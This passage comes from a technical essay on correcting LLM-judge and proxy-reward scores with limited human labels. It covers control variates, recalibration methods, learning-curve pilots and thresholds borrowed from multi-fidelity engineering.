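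If $N$ is much larger than $n$, nearly all the variance comes from the second sum, whose variance is that of $y - j$ divided by $n$. A judge that correlates weakly with people, like the grader that gives random marks, can make this variance larger than $\sigma_y^2/n$, the variance from human ratings alone.

The remedy is again to multiply the judge's scores by a coefficient $\lambda$, here in both sums. The variance is smallest at $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_y/\sigma_j$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and people, and it then equals

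$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\,(1 - R^2), \qquad R^2 = \rho^2.$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variance in human ratings that a straight line through the judge's scores explains. Using the judge's scores reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision by a fraction $R^2$, so a judge with $R^2 = 0.5$ halves it. Statisticians call a variable used this way a control variate.

The workers' ratings in Lyu and Thompson's data had a standard deviation of 1.94. The table shows how many ratings it takes to estimate their average to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence.

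| $R^2$ of the judge | Labels needed | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or no judge) | 1,450 | 0% |
| 0.085 | 1,320 | 8.5% |
| 0.25 | 1,080 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 720 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 290 | 80% |

These are best cases. They assume that the judge scores far more answers than people do and that the developer knows the right $\lambda$. If people label a tenth of the answers, a judge with $R^2 = 0.5$ saves about 45% instead of 50%.

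Disagreement between raters also limits $R^2$, because even a judge that gave every answer its exact true reward could not predict the random part of a label. If raters agree as little as the German tax evaluators did, such a judge would have an $R^2$ of only about 0.37 against one evaluator's ratings. On the Linux exams, it could reach about 0.95. The judge therefore saves the smallest share of labels on tasks where raters disagree most, which are also the tasks that need the most labels.

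Lyu and Thompson cite a proof that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

### How much real judges explain

To test how much labels could improve the judges' scores, Lyu and Thompson fitted a non-decreasing recalibration map (isotonic regression) on four-fifths of the ratings and evaluated it on the rest, rotating through the five parts. The median bias was −1.18 points before calibration. Calibration reduced the average bias to at most 0.003 points for all 32 judges with nearly complete scores.

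However, the judges contributed little to this success. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated the probability that a worker would accept an answer, their estimate of the share of acceptable answers was within 0.1 percentage points of the workers' share. A constant fitted to the same labels, without any judge, was about as accurate. Enough labels alone give the right average, so an unbiased average after calibration is not evidence that the judge helped.

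The best calibrated judge had an $R^2$ of 0.085 for individual ratings. By the formula above, it can reduce the standard deviation of an estimated average by at most

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.085} \approx 4.3\%,$$

which is worth 8.5% of the labels. In practice, the gain was often zero. Lyu and Thompson's main version of the prediction-powered estimator had the same standard deviation as human ratings alone, at the median, and wider confidence intervals at every label budget they tried. A simpler version with a tuned coefficient had between 96% and 102% of the standard deviation of human ratings alone.

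The judges may be better than an $R^2$ of 0.085 suggests. Each answer had only one rating, so Lyu and Thompson can't tell whether a disagreement came from the judge or the worker. When they split the ratings in half and compared the two halves' averages for each occupation, the estimated reliability was only 0.093. Much of the unexplained variance may be noise that no judge could predict.

They also trained a simple model from scratch on 36,649 worker ratings, using only how often words appear in each answer. It ordered 64.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 63.1% for the median judge and 65.8% for the best judge, which had been fine-tuned. A judge that has seen few or no ratings therefore does roughly as well here as a crude model trained on tens of thousands of labels. A better model trained from scratch would probably need fewer labels to do as well.

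### When the labelled answers are not typical

The prediction-powered estimator assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled answers as on the rest. This assumption fails if a developer labels answers from one system and then uses the correction to evaluate a better one.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, study this problem for judges that mark each answer correct or incorrect. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $q_0$ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, and $\theta$ the true share of correct answers. The judge then accepts a share

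$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta), \quad \text{so} \quad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The labels are needed only to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and the developer labels answers from a weak system that is right 25% of the time. The judge accepts 45% of them, 20 points too many. A new system is right 50% of the time, and the judge accepts 60% of its answers. Subtracting the old error of 20 points gives 40%, while the formula above gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their estimator stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, while the prediction-powered estimator becomes biased.

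This robustness costs labels. With randomly chosen labelled answers and unlimited judge scores, the variance of their estimator works out at

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1 - R^2}{R^2},$$

so it is better than human ratings alone only if $R^2$ is above one half. If half of the answers are correct, and the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and none met the condition. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did.

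The judges in the Chatbot Arena result could still save labels. For a judge with $R^2 = 0.4$, the estimator of Lee and colleagues needs 50% more labels than using people alone, while the prediction-powered estimator needs 40% fewer. The developer has to decide whether the labelled answers are similar enough to the new ones to use the prediction-powered estimator. Even the robust estimator assumes that $q_0$ and $q_1$ stay the same, which fails if the new system makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

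### The scale of the scores

Quantile matching corrects the scale by giving each judge score the human rating with the same rank in its distribution. For example, if 30% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower, and the lowest 30% of human ratings go up to 4, a judge's 3 becomes a 4. In symbols,

$$h(j) = F_H^{-1}\bigl(F_J(j)\bigr),$$

where $F_J(j)$ is the share of judge scores no higher than $j$, and $F_H$ is the same function for human ratings. On a five-point scale, this means learning only a few numbers.

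Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared a version of this method that updates after every label with 16 other corrections, using four judges and five datasets of human ratings from 1 to 5. Quantile matching ranked first overall. Its median error on individual answers was 0.53 points, 31% lower than the raw judge's, although one other method reached 0.52. Quantile matching also reduced the distance between the judge's distribution and the human distribution by 28%.

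Most of the benefit came from the early labels. For methods that learn from one label or one small batch at a time, the median error after 100 labels was about 2% above the error after all the labels, and after 200 labels it was about the same. For methods that fit all their labels at once, ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%.

The rubric mattered more than the number of labels. On BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own scoring rubric, no method came within 5% of the average error that methods using all the labels achieved across the datasets. A single correction for all the tasks probably averages over errors that differ from task to task. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each rubric or quality, but each correction then needs its own labels, so ten rubrics at 100 labels each would take 1,000.

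Matching the scale of the human ratings can make the scores of individual answers less accurate. Suppose the corrected scores have the same average and variance as the human ratings, and a correlation of $\rho$ with them. The average squared error is then $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of the human ratings. The best straight-line correction has an error of $1-\rho^2$ times that variance, because it moves uncertain scores towards the average.

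| Correlation $\rho$ | Matching the human scale | Best straight line | Average rating for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1 |

When a judge's correlation with human ratings is below 0.5, correcting its scores to match the human scale predicts individual ratings worse than giving every answer the average rating. The median rank correlation in Subasic and colleagues' experiments was 0.494. If the ordinary correlation was similar, the typical judge was close to this threshold.

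The straight line has the opposite fault and produces too few high and low scores. Suppose people accept 60% of answers and their average rating is 6.8. If the judge is uninformative, the line corrects every score to 6.8, so no answer reaches the threshold of 7. Lyu and Thompson found a milder form of this error. After they calibrated the scores to predict the average rating, the share of answers scoring at least 7 was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. A developer who needs that share should fit the correction to it directly.

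### The rating of each answer

Morandi compared a simple and a flexible way to predict individual ratings. The data were 1,700 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The average of the four ratings stood in for the human rating. Morandi then simulated a judge with a formula that lowered these ratings, compressed their spread, made the scale nonlinear, raised the scores of some wordy answers and added noise.

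Morandi fitted two recalibration maps on 100 or 1,500 labels and tested them on 200 other answers. The simple map is a straight line, $\alpha + \beta j$. The flexible one is a flow, in which a small neural network moves each score gradually to its corrected value. Average error is the mean absolute difference between the scores and the GPT-4 ratings. Shape error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the corrected scores have the same distribution as the ratings.

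| Correction | Labels | Bias of the average | Average error | Correlation | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Flow | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Flow | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

Morandi recommends the straight line for about 100 labels and the flow for 1,000 or more. With 1,500 labels, the flow was clearly better at predicting individual ratings. With 100, the straight line did better on the average and on shape, but the flow had a slightly lower average error and a higher correlation. The straight line's advantage on shape may also be due to chance, because when Morandi repeated its fit on 50 random versions of the data, the shape error with 100 labels averaged 0.060, about the same as the flow's 0.058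 in its only run.

The straight line stopped improving because it has only two parameters, and with 100 labels the noise in estimating them adds only about 2% to its squared error. The flow could keep improving because Morandi had built a nonlinear error into the judge that no straight line can remove. Fifteen times as many labels reduced the flow's average error by 6%.

The artificial judge is also unusually good. Its correlation of 0.896 gives an $R^2$ of 0.80, while the real judges in Lyu and Thompson's audit reached at most 0.085. The experiment shows how the two corrections behave when the judge's score is informative, but not how many labels a developer would need with a real judge and human ratings.

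Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used real LLM judges and human labels in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. Their method, Bridge, converts the probabilities that the judge gives to each possible rating into one underlying score, then fits the human ratings to that score. In its simplest form, it learns five numbers for a five-point rating and three for a comparison that allows ties.

They tested this on BiGGen Bench and on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using six judges and 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 labels, with ten random samples of labels for each size. The corrected judges predicted human labels more accurately than the raw ones and were better calibrated. Bridge also did at least as well as ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, and its advantage was largest on BiGGen Bench. Subasic and colleagues found that dataset the hardest to calibrate, which is compatible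 with this result because a correction can improve a judge a lot and still leave it worse than judges on other datasets.

Bridge can also correct for features of the answer, such as length or formatting, which a recalibration map does not. On both datasets, the judges rated longer answers lower than people did, other things being equal. Developers often assume that judges overrate longer answers, but a correction that penalised length would have made these judges worse.

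Finding such errors takes far more labels than fixing the scale. Maia Polo and colleagues checked how many of the feature effects that were statistically significant in the full data could also be found in a random part of it. On Chatbot Arena, they found 8% of these effects with about 500 labels and 69% with about 3,750. On BiGGen Bench, they found 60% with half of the data, or roughly 1,400 labels. Adding the features improved predictions, but most of the total improvement came from the simple version without them.

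### Training on a corrected judge

All these experiments corrected scores for evaluation, on answers that already existed. None of them trained a model to get a high corrected score.

Corrections that work well for evaluation may do little in training, because neither adding a constant nor quantile matching moves a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. In Subasic and colleagues' experiments, the median rank correlation with human ratings was the same before and after calibration. If a judge gives its highest scores to answers that exploit one of its weaknesses, those answers stay at the top after either correction.

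Correcting for features of the answer could remove this incentive if the labels include enough answers that exploit the judge, but the judge's error can still change as training changes the answers. To find out how many labels a judge needs as a training reward, researchers would have to train a model on the corrected scores, collect new human ratings of its answers, and count how many more labels the correction needs after each round of training.

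## How can one choose between correcting the proxy and starting afresh?

A developer can try both on the same few hundred labels and see which better predicts labels that neither was trained on. The choice doesn't have to be final, because labels collected for a correction also work for learning the reward from scratch. A sensible course is to start with a simple correction, keep fitting the alternatives as labels come in, and switch when one of them predicts better.

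### A pilot with 300 labels

1. Draw 300 cases at random from the system's current outputs and have experts score them. Have a second expert score 50 of them again to estimate the label noise.
2. Set 100 of the cases aside. No method may use them for fitting or for choosing its settings.
3. Fit each candidate to 50, then 100, then all 200 of the remaining labels. The candidates are the proxy alone, the proxy with a fitted scale and constant, the proxy plus a correction in a few named features, the proxy plus a penalised correction in all the features, and the reward from scratch.
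4. Measure each candidate's squared error on the 100 held-out labels and plot it against the number of labels used for fitting. This plot is called a learning curve.
5. Train a policy on the most promising reward, or take the top-scoring 1% of a large batch of outputs. Label 50 of these cases and work out their error separately.

The result from a single subset of 50 labels may be misleading by chance, so the developer should average over several random subsets of each size. Park, Haftka and Kim (2016), in *Remarks on multi-fidelity surrogates*, repeated their comparisons of simulation methods with 100 different sets of sample points and found that the choice of points could change which method performed best.

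Each method also needs new settings for each number of labels. Viering and Loog (2021) warn in *The Shape of Learning Curves* that fixed settings make the curves look worse than they should, because the best settings can depend strongly on the number of labels. In the pilot, fixed settings could make learning from scratch look bad merely because its penalty suited a different number of labels.

If the labels are comparisons, the developer can replace the squared error with the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs. The pairs must be split carefully, because one outcome can appear in many of them. In the tomato world of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 361 comparisons came from only 38 runs. If a random tenth of the pairs were held out, almost every run in them would also have been used for fitting, so a correction that memorised the runs would appear to perform very well. Holding out four runs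 of each kind avoids this, but leaves only 16 pairs for testing and 225 for fitting, with the other 120 unused.

The 50 labels in the last step show whether the reward is too high for what training will favour, an error that an average over all cases would hide. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, 50 labels are usually enough to detect an average overestimate of 0.4 or more.

### Where the curves cross

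Suppose learning from scratch has a squared error of $200/n$, as in the 200-feature example, and a simple correction has an error of $0.02 + 18/n$. The correction has 18 unknowns, and 0.02 is the part of the proxy's error that it can never fit. The two are equal when

$$\frac{200}{n} = 0.02 + \frac{18}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{182}{0.02} = 9{,}100.$$

Correcting the proxy is better than learning from scratch below 9,100 labels and worse above. With the best shrinkage, the error of learning from scratch becomes $200/(n+200)$, which only moves the crossover to about 8,900.

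The same formulas give the number of labels each method needs for a given squared error. An error of 0.05 takes 600 labels with the correction and 4,000 from scratch, and an error of 0.03 takes 1,800 and about 6,700. Learning from scratch reaches an error of 0.02 with 10,000 labels, but the correction cannot reach it with any number of labels.

But a developer who reaches 9,100 labels could also use a richer correction. Suppose it has 60 unknowns and can fit all but 0.005 of the proxy's error.

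| Labels | Simple correction | Richer correction | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.200 |
| 5,000 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 50,000 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The richer correction does better than the simple one above 2,800 labels, and learning from scratch does better than the richer correction only above 28,000. Someone who compared only the simple correction with learning from scratch would abandon the proxy about 19,000 labels too early.

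The pilot can't find these crossovers directly. With 200 labels for fitting, the simple correction has an error of 0.11 and the richer one 0.305, so a developer relying on the pilot would choose the simple one, although the richer one is better at 5,000 labels. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, reports that crossing curves also make selection harder for a common method that tries many models on a little data and keeps only the best for the next round. The developer should therefore keep all the candidates after the pilot and refit them as labels accumulate, which takes more computation but no extra labels.

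Extrapolating the learning curves can help to plan a labeling budget. Viering and Loog advise using a formula in which the error can level off above zero, such as $a + b/n$. They also warn that a formula can overfit the points on a learning curve, so some points should be held out to test the fit.

### Keeping the correction under control

The main safeguard is a penalty that shrinks the correction towards zero, so that with few labels the result stays close to the proxy. Suppose the correction has 200 uncorrelated, standardised features, and the method minimises

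$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - p(x_i) - \delta \cdot x_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \|\delta\|^2.$$

The penalty shrinks every weight in $\delta$ to about $n/(n+\lambda)$ of its unpenalized value, where $n$ is the number of labels. With noise variance 1, the best $\lambda$ is 200 divided by the squared norm of the true correction, or 5,000 for a norm of 0.2. The method then keeps 9% of the unpenalized correction at 500 labels, 50% at 5,000 and 91% at 50,000.

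This penalty has less effect as labels are added, because the first term grows with the number of labels while $\lambda$ stays the same. Many programs minimise the average error instead of the sum, and a fixed penalty then has the same effect however many labels there are. At 50,000 labels, the method would still keep only 9% of the correction, with a squared error of 0.033, against 0.004 with the right amount of shrinkage. To avoid this, the developer can divide the penalty by the number of labels, much as the decaying penalties in reward repair do, or choose it again whenever new labels arrive.

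The norm of the true correction is unknown, so the developer has to choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. The developer splits the fitting labels into, say, ten parts, fits on nine of them with several values of $\lambda$, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. The values should include one large enough to make the correction disappear, so that cross-validation can select the proxy alone. A common precaution is to pick the strongest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the lowest, since small differences in error between penalties are mostly noise.

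The method should fit the proxy's scale, which is not penalized, together with the correction. Park and colleagues show why with an example in which the approximate function is half the accurate one plus a straight line. Choosing the scale first, to make the two functions agree as closely as possible, gave a scale of 0.5 and left a difference too complicated to learn from a few accurate samples. Fitting both together gave a scale of 2 and a straight-line correction, and the result was almost perfect.

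If the held-out error of a simple correction stops falling, either the correction can't represent the remaining error or that error is only label noise. The residuals on the held-out cases help to tell which. If they rise or fall with the proxy's score or with some feature, there is a pattern that a richer correction could learn. For language model judges, Morandi recommends starting with a straight line and collecting the 1,000 or more labels needed for a flexible map only if the residuals show a pattern.

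Morandi also suggests a test for proxies that recalibration cannot fix. If there is more than a 5% chance that the line's slope is below 0.3, the developer should fix the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores. This test works only if the judge and the people spread their scores about equally widely. A perfect judge that marks out of 100 would fail it, because its slope against people who mark out of 5 is about 0.05.

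Each comparison on the same held-out labels makes the winner look a little better than it is. Adding a fifth of every new batch to the held-out set reduces this bias and makes the comparisons more precise as the candidates get closer.

### Thresholds from engineering

Engineers have looked for rules that would tell them in advance whether approximate simulations are worth using. Toal (2015), in *Some Considerations Regarding the Use of Multi-fidelity Kriging*, compared two ways to spend the same computing budget on four test functions. One spent it all on accurate simulations. The other replaced some of them with approximate ones and learned a scale and a correction. He varied the cost of the approximate simulations, their share of the budget and their correlation with the accurate ones, and recommends using them only if:

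- the squared correlation $r^2$ between approximate and accurate results is above 0.9,
- between 10% and 80% of the budget goes to approximate simulations, and
- there are clearly more approximate than accurate simulations.

In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (2024), Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues suggest using a proxy when its $R^2$ with the accurate measurement is above 0.8 and it costs less than a tenth as much. They also found that the proxy's advantage could disappear at very small and very large budgets.

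The rules about computing time and budget matter little for most proxy rewards, because a formula or a piece of code can score every case with almost no computing time. The rule about correlation matters more. Toal found that when the correlation was too low, the combined method did worse than accurate simulations alone given the same computing time, and adding accurate simulations did not close the gap. The size of the approximate model's errors mattered much less, because a fitted scale can remove large errors if the correlation is high.

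One of Toal's cases shows how much harm a bad proxy can do. The target was an aircraft wing section's drag averaged over three speeds, and the approximate result was its drag at only one of them. With 150 full simulations and no approximate ones, the model's predictions had an $r^2$ of 0.937. Replacing 50 of the full simulations with 250 approximate ones raised it to 0.957 when drag at the chosen speed correlated strongly with the average, but lowered it to 0.221 when the two were almost unrelated. Setting the scale of the unrelated results to zero would have excluded them, but in Toal's tests the fitted scale often stayed far from zero even when the correlation was low.

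*Issues in Deciding Whether to Use Multifidelity Surrogates* (Fernández-Godino, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes a turbine study that tested whether engineers can tell from the data when starting afresh is better. In 123 cases, a model using only the 4 to 12 accurate simulations was better than one that also used approximate ones. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting criterion, set the scale on the approximate results to zero, and so ignored them, in only 3 of these cases. Cross-validation identified 67. Both criteria favoured the correction because it varied less than the accurate results and so seemed easier to learn. The paper concludes that engineers "may still lack a dependable criterion".

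They also reviewed 102 papers, of which 17 reported enough to compare the computation used by approximate simulations with the computation saved over a whole design process. They found no clear relationship between the two. They advise using approximate simulations mainly when one can't run enough accurate ones, and treating high correlation as the most important consideration when choosing between approximate models. If accurate simulations are very scarce, they suggest using the approximate ones to find the most important variables and limiting the correction to those. A developer could do the same with a proxy reward by fitting the correction only to features that strongly affect the proxy's score, but this would miss anything the proxy leaves out.

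### The same thresholds with human labels

The simulations in these studies contain little or no random noise, but human labels contain a lot. This changes the threshold for correlation in two ways.

As with language model judges, noise limits the $R^2$ that a proxy can reach against single labels. If the true reward has variance 1 and the labels have noise variance $\sigma^2$, the limit is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. To estimate the proxy's $R^2$ with the true reward, the developer has to divide the measured $R^2$ by this limit. The correlation between the two experts' scores on the 50 doubly scored cases estimates the limit, but only roughly. If that correlation is 0.37, as low as the agreement among the German tax evaluators, the 95% margin is about ±0.24. A measured $R^2$ of 0.30 could then correspond to an $R^2$ with the true reward anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.

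Noise also makes learning from scratch slower, so a less accurate proxy is still worth keeping. In the 200-feature example, learning from scratch with the best shrinkage has a squared error of about $200\sigma^2/(n+200\sigma^2)$. A rescaled proxy without any further correction has an error of $1-R^2$, so it is better when

$$R^2 > \frac{n}{n + 200\,\sigma^2}.$$

| Noise variance | $R^2$ needed against 300 labels | $R^2$ needed against 3,000 labels | Highest $R^2$ measurable on single labels |
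|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

With 300 nearly noise-free labels, the limit is close to Toal's 0.9. With noise variance 4, a proxy with an $R^2$ of 0.27 is good enough, although its measured $R^2$ against single labels would be only about 0.05. A developer who applied the engineering threshold to the measured value would discard a useful proxy. The table applies only to this example, and correcting the proxy would lower the limits further.

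The engineers' fitting methods also need changes. Fernández-Godino and colleagues note that kriging, which most of these studies use, usually assumes that every result is correct and works poorly with very noisy ones. But cross-validation has far more data with a few hundred labels than with the handful of simulations in the turbine study. In the pilot, the error at 200 labels is 0.11 for the simple correction and about 0.5 for learning from scratch. The measured gap on 100 held-out labels has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the pilot will nearly always favor the better method at that size.

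### What a few hundred labels cannot show

The pilot is too small to measure the error that would remain however many labels the correction was trained on. With noise variance 1, the squared error measured on 100 held-out labels has a standard deviation of about 0.16, eight times the remaining error of 0.02 in the crossover example. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 would take more than 20,000 held-out labels. If the remaining error is 0.01 instead of 0.02, the crossover rises from 9,100 labels to 18,200, and if it is 0.04, the crossover falls to 4,550.

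With $B$ labels in total, the simple correction beats learning from scratch if the part it can't fit is below $182/B$, which is 0.18 for 1,000 labels and 0.009 for 20,000. The correction is therefore a fairly safe choice on a small label budget. Someone with a large budget should decide again at, say, 1,000 and 5,000 labels.

A set of 300 random labels is also likely to miss rare errors. The 50 labels on favoured cases help only with exploits the current policy has already found, so the developer has to draw and label a new set after further training.

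A lower error on held-out labels doesn't guarantee a better policy either. In the tomato world, the error at the sprinkler affects very few cases but ruins the policy. An error from potential-based shaping can be large and harmless. The only direct test is to train a policy on each of the two or three best rewards and have people compare the policies without knowing which reward produced each.

Finally, the held-out labels have the same faults as the labels used for fitting. If all the experts overlook the same factual mistakes, a correction that learns to overlook them too will have the lowest held-out error. Even a pilot with many ordinary labels needs a different kind to detect this problem, such as labels from 30 cases that experts check line by line against sources.
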